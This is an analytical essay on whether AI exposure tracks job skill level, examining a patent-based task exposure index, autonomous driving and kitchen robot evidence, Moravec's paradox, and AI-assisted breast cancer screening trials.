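$$\text{AII}_j = \frac{\text{tasks of occupation } j \text{ with } \alpha_t > p_{90}}{\text{all tasks of occupation } j}$$

Every task counts equally, however important it is and however long it takes.

### Seven of a radiologist's 17 tasks

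For radiologists, the task that most closely matches a patent is performing or interpreting diagnostic imaging such as MRI, CT and PET scans. The patent describes neural networks that combine the reconstruction of scans with radiomics, the extraction of measurements from medical images. Its similarity to the task is 0.857. Six more of the occupation's 17 tasks pass the cut-off, so the AII is 7/17, or 0.41.

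Premise 3 of the common claim is that the tasks of a job share the job's level. Radiology requires about as much schooling as any job. If all 17 of its tasks were at that level, and if level decided what AI can do, they should all fall on the same side of the cut-off. They don't, so either the tasks differ in level or level doesn't decide exposure. We can't tell from the AII which assumption is wrong, but the common claim depends on both.

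The method marks a tenth of all tasks as affected, so some jobs would have a mixture of affected and unaffected tasks even if the matches were meaningless. If tasks were marked at random, a job with 17 tasks would usually have one or two affected tasks, and only about one such job in 1,300 would have seven or more. Radiologists' tasks therefore resemble AI patents more than most tasks do, although this could be because the descriptions share vocabulary rather than because the machines can do the tasks.

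Elevator installers have a much lower score. Webb's word-matching method ranked them among the most exposed occupations, which he acknowledged was a false positive. Septiandri and colleagues found a close match for only one of the installers' 20 tasks, which was locating faults in brakes, motors, switches and control systems with test equipment. They found no close match for assembling elevator cars, bolting rails to the walls of shafts or connecting wires.

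How exposure is spread across a job's tasks may also matter for employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which AI's effect on a firm's demand for an occupation depends on the average exposure of the occupation's tasks and on how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them. Knowing only that a job is labelled "advanced" is not enough to determine either one.

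### Similar training, different scores

Septiandri and colleagues also averaged the AII for each level of required education, weighting each occupation by its number of workers. Jobs that need a community college or bachelor's degree score highest, and jobs that need a high school diploma or less score lowest. Premise 2 predicts the opposite order. Scores don't rise further for jobs that need a master's degree, so exposure doesn't increase steadily with education.

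The five highest-scoring occupations are cardiovascular technologists (16 of 25 tasks, or 0.64), sound engineering technicians (0.57), nuclear medicine technologists (0.53), and air traffic controllers and MRI technologists (both 0.52). The five lowest are insurance underwriters, people who grade and sort farm products, supervisors of aircraft cargo handling, dredge operators, and pile driver operators. Frey and Osborne had ranked insurance underwriters among the occupations most likely to be automated.

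The article describes the high scorers as mainly white-collar and the low scorers as mainly blue-collar. That is true on average, but both lists of 20 contain many exceptions, and jobs with broadly similar training appear at opposite ends:

| Kind of work | Among the 20 most affected | Among the 20 least affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical specialists | Orthodontists (0.50), neurologists (0.46), radiologists (0.41) | Podiatrists |
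| Office and text work | Medical transcriptionists (0.40) | Proofreaders, brokerage clerks |
| Operating machines | Industrial truck and tractor operators (0.45), knitting and weaving machine operators (0.40) | Pile driver operators, dredge operators |
| Service work | Security guards (0.43) | Short-order cooks, door-to-door sales workers |

Security guards score slightly higher than radiologists, despite the large difference in schooling. The guards' closest match is operating detectors to screen people for prohibited articles, so both jobs include interpreting sensor output. Many of the other high scorers also work with instruments, recordings or screens. Machine-readable input seems to predict a high AII better than the difficulty of the work does.

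### Four kinds of work on which the measures disagree

Septiandri and colleagues compared their results with four older measures. They found agreement that manual labor in sectors such as construction has low exposure, and disagreement about four other kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne | 2018 machine-learning rubric | Felten and colleagues | Webb | AII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and nonspecialized (cooks, waiters, dishwashers) | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
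| Skilled and interpersonal (teachers, chief executives) | Low | Mostly low | High | Low | Low |
| Done with AI-enhanced equipment (MRI technologists) | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Data analysis (software developers, chemists) | Low | High | High | High | High |

The first two kinds of work both score low on the AII, although one is basic and the other advanced. A ranking by skill level alone would not group cooks with chief executives and separate both from MRI technologists. The four older measures split evenly on basic work. The AII agrees with the majority of them in the other three rows, but this is weak support because Webb's measure also uses patents and could share the AII's errors.

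Cooks score low because few US patents on AI resemble their manual tasks. Septiandri and colleagues checked whether the scores depend on the country by adding patents from China, Japan and South Korea. The new scores correlated at 0.93 with the old ones, so the overall ranking hardly changed. But the additions, mostly the Chinese patents, brought bakers into the group of potentially affected jobs, along with dredge operators, who are second from the bottom in the US ranking. A low score for a particular job may therefore mean only that American inventors have patented little for it, so the result for cooks is less secure than the overall ranking.

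Septiandri and colleagues attribute the low scores of teachers and managers to tasks such as negotiating contracts, attending meetings and teaching in person, for which they found no AI patents. They concede that inventors may file fewer patents on personal interaction, and that companies can keep a system secret instead of patenting it. A missing patent is therefore poor evidence that AI can't do the task. The older measures are also weak on this kind of work. The 2018 rubric rates managers low but concierges high, perhaps because only one of its 23 items concerns interaction with people.

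Teaching also involves more than personal contact. Nokia Bell Labs' *AII*, an interactive display of the study's data, lists each job's five most affected tasks with the patents they resemble. In its example, a teacher's lesson planning matches a patent for automated personalized learning. Teaching can have a low average and still include a task that closely matches a patent, as in radiology.

A close match between a patent and a job that uses AI-enhanced equipment does not show that the machine replaces the operator. The top match for MRI technologists is a patent on using a neural network to detect patient movement. A technologist with such a scanner would still have to prepare the patient and run the examination. Frey and Osborne's low scores for these jobs may reflect the work that remains, while the AII counts the parts that new equipment affects.

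Septiandri and colleagues address this difficulty with a second score, for augmentation, which compares patents with detailed job titles from a census index instead of with tasks. From this score, they expect AI to assist hearing aid specialists rather than replace them, and note that no patent matches the task of counseling patients and families about hearing loss. They also count neurologists, software engineers and air traffic controllers among the jobs that AI assists, so even they do not treat a high AII as a prediction of replacement.

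The data analysis row has the clearest matches. Patents on code review, network troubleshooting and image processing describe what people in data analysis jobs do, and Frey and Osborne's low scores for these jobs look dated. The jobs usually require a degree, so they are the study's best evidence against the idea that advanced skills protect workers from exposure.

### Is scanning items affected, and does routineness matter?

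The study's best-known example of affected basic work is scanning items. The example may be right, but the published results don't establish it, because neither the article nor its supplement reports a score for scanning goods in a shop. The nearest task in the supplement is operating scanners to digitize negatives and prints, which is done by photographic process workers. The patent closest to that task, with a similarity of 0.817, is for generating line drawings from photographs, not for scanning. Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, who also deal with goods, are among the 20 least affected occupations.

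The evidence on routineness is more mixed than the study's conclusion suggests. Septiandri and colleagues write that some occupations score high because their tasks follow a very specific sequence and have machine-readable inputs and outputs. This is close to what economists meant by routine work in 2003. Those economists gave diagnosing a patient and writing a program as examples of nonroutine tasks, but parts of both can follow explicit rules.

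*The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) examined the question more directly with the same matching method. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled 1,866 tasks as mental or physical, solo or collaborative, and predictable or unpredictable, and 24 people checked the labels. The team also scored patents on an index based on how later patents cited them. An invention counts as "disruptive" if later patents cite it without citing the older work it built on, and as "consolidating" if they cite both together. The team labeled only the patents in the top and bottom quarters of the index.

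They then shuffled the task labels at random many times to see what chance alone would produce. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between the real result and the random average, and values above about 2 are rarely due to chance. Tasks matched to consolidating patents were predictable (z = 6.6), physical (6.7) and solo (4.8) more often than in the random shuffles. Tasks matched to disruptive patents were more often mental (3.8).

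Kim and colleagues also report that disruptive patents match unpredictable tasks, but the z-score is only 1.2, so this could easily be chance. Their results for the other group of patents support the part of the common claim about routine work. But predictable tasks are not quite the same as routine ones, and the patents date from 2015 to 2019.

### Problems with the cut-off and the matches

Because the cut-off is the 90th percentile of similarity, about a tenth of tasks count as affected regardless of what AI can do. If AI improved and all similarities rose together, the cut-off would rise with them and every AII would stay the same. The score therefore ranks jobs relative to one another. An AII of 0.41 does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of a radiologist's work.

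In the 2023 version, which used 12,984 patents, six of orthodontists' ten tasks passed the cut-off. In the 2024 version, which used nearly twice as many patents, only five did, although AI had not become worse at orthodontics. More patents give every task more chances of a close match, which probably raised the cut-off. The team had also moved to a newer edition of O*NET, which may have affected the result.

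Septiandri and colleagues defend the 90th percentile as a compromise. A lower cut-off would let in more unrelated patents, since every task has a closest patent even if none is relevant. At the 95th percentile, 55 percent of occupations would have no affected tasks. This is a reasonable way to choose a cut-off for a ranking, but it doesn't justify their statement that 45 percent of the tasks of industrial truck and tractor operators "have been automated". A patent describes an invention, and as they acknowledge, companies sometimes file one only to block competitors.

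Text similarity also produces some odd pairs. For example, operators of computer-controlled machine tools change machine programs and enter new specifications. The patent closest to this task, with a similarity of 0.837, is about recording a network device's configuration changes in a blockchain ledger. Driving an industrial truck and a patent on autonomous truck unloading are a much better match, but their similarity is only 0.830. Any cut-off strict enough to remove the first pair would also remove the second.

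In another case, one patent on planning radiotherapy matches the work of both radiation therapists and substance abuse counselors, who also write "treatment plans". Software that plans radiation doses would be little help to a counselor, but Septiandri and colleagues present this overlap as an advantage because one patent can reach several sectors.

Two of the researchers independently judged whether the patent was relevant to the task in each of 100 randomly chosen pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied similar standards, but not how many of the patents were relevant, because two people can also agree that a patent is irrelevant.

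Septiandri and colleagues also tested the method on older technologies. They scored occupations against patents for robots and for software and compared the scores with US census data from 1980 to 2010. After allowing for industry, education, pay and how easily firms could move the work abroad, they found that robots were associated with a 9 percent fall in employment and a 4 percent fall in wages, and software with falls of 10 and 7 percent.

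The robot result looks less firm in the supplement. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure is associated with anything from an 18 percent rise in employment to a 9 percent fall, depending on the controls. The estimate is negative only when the model controls for workers' education. That control is reasonable, because the supply of less educated workers was shrinking for reasons other than robots, but the change of sign makes the result weak validation. The employment estimates for software and the wage estimates for both technologies support the method better, because they are negative in every version.

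Septiandri and colleagues also argue that AI may displace few workers because it affects sectors that are short of staff. They found a correlation of 0.58 between a sector's AII and its 2022 vacancy rate, but only after they removed accommodation and food services, where many of the cooks and waiters work, as an outlier. With all sectors included, the correlation was 0.28, which is not statistically significant.

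The age of the patents causes the most obvious errors. The collection ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and only about 6 percent of the patents in the 2023 version contained the term "natural language processing". Proofreaders rank among the 20 least affected occupations. When the team extended the patents back to 2010, paralegals and telemarketers also fell into that group. All three jobs consist largely of working with language, and a ranking based on current systems would be unlikely to put them at the bottom.

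Newer patents might not solve this completely. Medical transcriptionists score 0.40 because a patent on summarizing clinical reports mentions the same documents they work with. A patent for a general language model need not mention proofreading, legal files or sales calls, so its text may not resemble descriptions of those tasks even if the model can do them all. The AII is probably better at detecting specialized machines than general ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that patent studies also measure similarity in different ways, from simple keywords to language models, so there is no standard patent ranking to check the AII against.

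### Workers with the same job title do different tasks

The AII uses the same 17 tasks for all radiologists, but one may spend the day reading scans while another trains junior doctors. Surveys of workers about their own jobs can detect such differences.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, combined surveys from 53 countries in which workers reported how often they did activities such as reading professional journals, using spreadsheets or doing physical work for long periods. They used the US answers to estimate how these activities relate to the abilities in Felten and colleagues' measure, then calculated an exposure score for each worker. The US scores, averaged by occupation, had a correlation of 0.91 with the original measure.

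Differences in tasks within occupations explained 78 percent of the variation in average exposure between countries. The gap was especially large for managers, professionals and technicians, whose work was less exposed in poorer countries than in the United States. Applying American task lists to poorer countries overstates their exposure.

Exposure also varied with education within occupations. Across all occupations, workers with a college-level education had exposure scores 0.70 US standard deviations higher than similar workers with only primary schooling. Within the same broad occupational group, the gap was still 0.40. Within these groups, workers with the best results in a literacy test also scored 0.13 higher than those at the test's second level. Lewandowski and colleagues explain that more skilled workers do more analysis and information processing even when they have the same job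 title. On this measure, workers who moved to more advanced tasks within their occupation would usually become more exposed.

British data suggest a smaller role for such differences. Within detailed occupations, graduates were only slightly more exposed than other workers. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the British index, found that comparing workers within detailed occupations also removed at least 85 percent of the exposure gaps by sex, age and ethnicity.

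The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The British comparison uses narrower occupations, so it removes differences that the international one counts as differences within a group. In the British index, workers in the same occupation can differ only in how important they rate each activity, which limits how far apart their scores can be. Even if graduates and nongraduates in one occupation have similar average scores, individual workers' scores can be quite different.

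They also disagree about change over time. In Britain, average exposure rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2017 and 2023–24, almost entirely because exposed occupations grew. In 13 other high-income countries, Lewandowski and colleagues found that the rise between the early 2010s and the early 2020s came mainly from changes in the tasks people did within occupations, with greater computer use as the largest factor. Part of the difference could arise because their study covers a longer period for most of the countries and their score rises when workers report using email and spreadsheets more.

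## Basic work compared: scanning items, driving and cooking

Cashiers, taxi drivers and cooks can all start work without a college degree, so a ranking by schooling puts the three jobs close together. But shops have scanned groceries by machine for about half a century, driverless taxis have carried the public since 2020, and robots still often fail to cook a single dish in laboratory trials. If AI mastered basic work before advanced work, it should have reached all three jobs at about the same time.

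Splitting each job into steps helps to locate the difficulty:

| Step | Scanning an item | Driving a passenger | Cooking to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Read a printed code | Track lanes, signals, vehicles and people | Judge ripeness, browning, texture and smell |
| Deciding | Look up a price | Choose a path and speed from moment to moment | Time several dishes and adjust heat and seasoning |
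| Handling objects | Turn the package toward the reader | Almost none | Grip, cut, stir and flip food that is soft, wet or hot |
| Exceptions | Missing codes, age checks, theft | Roadworks, police directions | Missing ingredients, allergies, customers' changes |

### Scanning and self-checkout

A barcode spares the machine from having to recognize the product. The manufacturer prints a number on the package as a pattern of bars, the scanner reads the number, and the till looks up the price. The number even includes a check against misreading. In the 12-digit codes common in American shops, the last digit is chosen to make this sum a multiple of 10:

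$$3(d_1+d_3+d_5+d_7+d_9+d_{11}) + (d_2+d_4+d_6+d_8+d_{10}) + d_{12}$$

For the number 036000291452, the sum is 3 × 14 + 16 + 2 = 60. If the scanner reads the 9 as an 8, the sum drops to 59 and the till rejects the code. The till would also reject the code if any other single digit were misread. Every step follows an explicit rule, so reading a barcode is routine in the 2003 sense and doesn't require AI.

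Autor and colleagues explain in a footnote that machines can often do a task that seems to need adaptable vision or movement if people first control the surroundings. They credit the point to the economist Herbert Simon, who made it in 1960. Without barcodes, a till would have to tell thousands of products apart by sight, including crumpled bags and near-identical cans. Manufacturers removed that problem by putting barcodes on almost everything they sell. The ease of scanning is therefore weak evidence of how well machines would do basic work that nobody has rearranged for them.

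Self-checkout mostly shifts work from the cashier to the customer rather than automating it. At a staffed till, the machine already identifies each item and adds up the bill, and Autor and colleagues list cashiers' calculating among the functions that computers had taken over by 2003. The cashier still picks up each item, finds the code and turns it toward the scanner. At a self-checkout, the customer does this.

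Suppose a cashier needs two minutes to check out a basket. At a self-checkout, the customer needs three minutes, and one attendant watches six machines, which comes to half a minute of the attendant's time per customer. The shop now pays for half a minute of work per customer instead of two minutes, a fall of 75 percent. But the total time that customers and staff spend on the work of checking out rises from two minutes to three and a half.

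If automation means a machine does a task in a person's place, self-checkout is only partly automated. The machine takes the payment and checks the weight of the bag, but an unpaid customer still moves the items past the reader. This distinction makes no difference to a cashier whose hours are cut, but it matters for the claim that AI masters basic work first, because a shop can cut hours without any machine having learned to handle groceries.

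The remaining staff mainly handle exceptions, such as checking the age of a customer buying alcohol, finding the price of an item with a torn label, or deciding whether an unscanned item is a mistake or a theft. Image recognition can help with some exceptions, such as identifying loose fruit, but the others require authority or judgment about a person. A self-checkout can stop until someone comes to help, which a car in traffic cannot always do.

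### Driving

In 2003, Autor and colleagues thought city driving was one of the nonroutine tasks that computers could not do. To explain why, they quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi used driving as an example, since studying the theory of the motorcar does not teach anyone to drive. This unspoken know-how is called tacit knowledge. Autor and colleagues did expect computers to take over routine parts of the job, such as directing taxis to their destinations.

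Daniel Susskind, an economist at Oxford, uses driving to argue that economists who study tasks have often underestimated new technology. The 2003 description of driving was reasonable, but the conclusion drawn from it no longer held once programs could learn from examples.

Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the United States, began in 2009 as a Google project. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurance industry research institute IIHS, classes its vehicles as Level 4, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. No car can yet drive itself under all conditions, which would be Level 5. Early in 2026 Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and by the end of June its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

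Over that distance, Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82 percent. Waymo adjusts the human figure upward because drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, Waymo makes no such adjustment and finds a reduction of 95 percent. The advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where they had 88 against an expected 169. Both counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

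These are the company's own numbers, but the IIHS study reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers had in the same places. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

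The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, although freeways account for 22 percent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt, which affects the comparison of injuries more than that of crashes. Neither limit seems large enough to overturn the result for city streets, which the 2003 study described as out of reach.

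Freeways have caused more trouble, though people often find them simpler than city streets. Waymo stopped using them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the company was returning to them by late July. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere.

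Waymo's suspension of freeway service affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. But at the end of November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the faults were not limited to freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars had also failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

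In these incidents, the cars could steer, brake and follow a lane well, but they did not respond properly when cones or a police officer overrode the lane markings. Most adult drivers would find the right response obvious. Such exceptions are rare, so a car can handle them badly and still have a very good average record. They are also hard to hand over to a person, because a car that stops on a freeway to wait for help creates a new danger.

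### Cooking

Self-driving cars have one advantage over kitchen robots in that they control only steering, acceleration and braking and aim to avoid contact with other objects, while a cook has to touch and change almost everything. An onion slips, a sauce thickens, and a fish that was firm a minute ago falls apart when lifted, so the cook's next movement depends on how the last one changed the food.

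Making a fixed menu is easier to automate than cooking to order, because people can reduce the variety until simple machines can do the work, as they did with barcodes. A bakery line works this way. A restaurant that sells a few dishes from standard portions can do some of the same with dispensers and timed fryers, though someone must still stock and clean them. Such machines can take over paid kitchen work even if they can't cook anything else.

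General-purpose robots are meant to work without this preparation. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Vela* (2026) tested one on a wheeled robot with two arms that had to cook an egg cake. The task had four stages and began with filling a ladle with batter, pouring it into a pan, putting the ladle back and then adding the ingredients. The model did better than the systems it was compared with at every stage, with an average success rate of 67.5 percent.

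Averaging the success rates of separate stages makes a robot look closer to serving food than it is. If success at each stage were independent of the others, the robot would complete all four in at most 0.675⁴, or about 21 percent, of attempts. The figure could be higher if failures cluster in the same attempts. The test covered only one dish, with the tools and ingredients laid out in advance.

Another model did better at preparing breakfast. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), it succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a baseline model. With ten runs per task, that is roughly nine successes against seven, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On long tasks under conditions unlike those in training, the new model scored 82.5 percent and the baseline 47.5 percent, with partial credit for completed steps. This progress matters in kitchens, where conditions change constantly.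 But at a 90 percent success rate, a kitchen with a hundred orders a night would still have ten failures, even if every order were as easy as the test.

Cooking videos are hard for robots to learn from, and much of the difficulty comes after the machine has understood the recipe. *KitchenVLM* (2026) explains that the kitchen in the video differs from the robot's kitchen, and that the person in the video makes movements the robot can't. Its system therefore uses AI models that interpret images and text to check the robot's plan, look for missing or mismatched objects, judge whether each action is possible and add corrective steps.

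These trials show that in 2026, researchers still treat making a simple hot dish as a demanding test. The trials used research systems, so they don't show how many restaurants use robots or what a commercial machine can do. The older exposure measures gave cooks different ratings, and on this evidence the low ratings were more accurate for cooking to order.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of reversal in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay critical of the idea, quotes him as saying that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive the world and move around in it. People now call this Moravec's paradox, the idea that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse.

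Moravec (1991) reported in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. When researchers attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, computers at his university played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

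His explanation was evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. We fail to notice how hard seeing and moving are because everyone can do them.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this is incomplete, since basic communication is also old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks an ability must be both old and valuable for survival before evolution refines it much. He also argues that evolution could not have stored the skills themselves in our genes, because a brain holds perhaps 100 terabytes of information and the genome only a few hundred megabytes. Evolution must instead have shaped how the brain learns, which would explain why a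 person needs far less practice than a machine.

A machine that learns less efficiently can compensate with more data, and driving produces far more usable data than cooking. Every mile a driverless car travels can produce recordings from the same sensors that the next car will use. No comparable fleet of robots is cooking dinner, and a video of a chef doesn't record how hard the chef pressed on the knife. This shortage of data helps explain why cooking has been harder to automate than driving. Evolution alone doesn't explain the difference, because both jobs depend heavily on vision and movement. A car's simpler controls probably matter too.

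Tacit knowledge explains less of the difference between driving and cooking. Drivers and cooks both know things they can't put into words, yet machines now drive. Tacit knowledge was a strong barrier to automation when programmers had to state every rule. For programs that learn from examples, it is a barrier mostly where good examples are scarce, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on data.

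Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, combined these ideas into a score. Three AI models rated about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how far the task depends on tacit knowledge, and how large an advantage the brain's way of learning gives people. Management, technical and scientific jobs scored as most exposed, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as least. This can't confirm the paradox, because Schaal told the models to apply it. The ratings for tacit knowledge tended to go in the opposite direction from the other three, which is more informative. Schaal is inconsistent about how those ratings relate to pay, but in the discussion he concludes that better-paid workers have more tacit knowledge. If so, tacit knowledge may protect some advanced work while the need for dexterity protects basic work,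 and the explanations do not form a single scale of difficulty.

### Can the paradox predict what comes next?

Erdil uses the paradox to forecast which tasks AI will automate first. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers far outdo the average one, as in mathematics, and easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well. Evolution would have narrowed the differences in abilities it refined, so he expects AI to take over tasks earlier when human performance varies widely given equal training. His early candidates include parts of research, software engineering, digital art and remote management. He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer. Surgeons have many more years of schooling than the other two, so his forecast does not simply reverse the skill ranking.

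Moravec wrongly expected robots to "assemble and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients" in about 2000 to 2010, once they had computers that could do a billion calculations a second. Ordinary computers passed that speed long ago, so slow computers were not the only obstacle. He expected machines with most human abilities, including reasoning, only in 2030 to 2040. He therefore predicted that robots would cook before they could reason like people, while many now infer the opposite order from the paradox he described.

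*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the idea on a fair sample of tasks. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Across the full set, difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. But AI researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. If they leave out those 50, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* also concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

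Scanning a barcode is easy for both people and machines, so a forecast based on Moravec's paradox would get it wrong. Recognizing objects in pictures was a favorite example of a task easy only for people until machines improved sharply at it around 2012 and 2013. The scientific ideas behind that advance had largely existed since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Driving on city streets has since become easier for machines too.

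The paradox still describes kitchen robots fairly well in 2026, but it can't be used to predict when that will change. According to the critical essay, people who rely on it may take false comfort about robotics, since a breakthrough could come there as it did in vision. A cook's work is safer from automation today than a taxi driver's because robot hands and the data for training them are still limited, which has little to do with how long cooks spend in school.

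## Advanced work compared: reading medical images and dealing with people

Years of training also explain little about which tasks AI will automate within a single advanced job. An American radiologist usually trains for 13 years after high school, but only seven of the occupation's 17 tasks closely match an AI patent.

Three features of a task help explain such differences. If the input is digital, software can work from a file instead of having to look around a room or touch anything. If the answer can be checked, developers can find and correct the software's mistakes. If there are many past examples, software can learn the task from them without anyone stating the rules. The table applies these tests to parts of a radiologist's work, and its entries are rough judgments.

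| Task | Digital input? | Checkable answer? | Many past examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for cancer in a screening mammogram | Yes | Yes, by biopsy or by cancers that appear later | Yes |
| Recognize a rare disease on a scan | Yes | Often, by surgery or laboratory tests | No |
| Write the report | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Choose the right scan for a patient | Partly | Seldom | Some |
| Take a biopsy guided by images | Partly | Yes | Few that record the hand movements |
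| Explain a result to a frightened patient | No | Seldom | Few |

Only the first task has a clear yes in every column. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German program, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The work is repetitive but not routine, because nobody has written rules that work as well as a trained radiologist's judgment.

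One could defend the ranking by skill by calling screening the basic part of radiology. This has some merit, since Britain also lets specially trained radiographers, who aren't doctors, read mammograms. But these radiographers need far more training than most cooks do, and calling the task basic only after AI has learned it would be circular.

### AI in breast screening

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sorted the exams by risk, sent each one to one or two radiologists, and highlighted suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity,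 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
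| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. Radiologists still read every exam at least once, and the control group averaged slightly more than two readings per woman, so this design could not have cut readings by much more than half.

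It is harder to tell how much the women gained. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, is

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

At a rate of 1.55 per 1,000, the AI group had about 82 interval cancers, so its sensitivity was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

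Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presents the interval cancer result as a 12 percent reduction. The confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the trial hasn't established that AI prevents interval cancers. The trial did rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, as it was designed to do.

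A Spanish trial went further toward automation by letting AI clear low-risk exams alone. Radiologists also read all the images in the usual way, so the trial could compare the two strategies on the same 31,301 women without leaving any exam unread. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also called back 14.8 percent more women, an increase above the limit the trial had set. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the AI strategy cut workload by about two thirds while detection and callbacks stayed stable.

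Software working alone can also match a human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's system with the first of two human readers on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The system caught 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the human readers. Both figures are far below the Swedish ones, probably because the follow-up lasted 39 months and included cancers not yet visible at screening. Among 1,000 women without cancer, the system would have raised a false alarm for 57, compared with 48 for the human reader.

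A system that reads stored images accurately may not work in a clinic. When the Google team connected its system to 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the threshold for flagging an exam. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI could not read 10.4 percent of the exams it received because they met its exclusion criteria, and a coding error in an older computer system kept 29 percent of women's images from reaching it. AI support still led to 11 cancer diagnoses on top of the 106 from routine screening. A screening program that automated most of its reading would need radiologists for the excluded exams.

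Larger programs report similar gains, although without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that among 463,094 German women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, while calling back about the same share of women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and reading work fell by a third. These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of AI from other differences between the clinics, readers or years.

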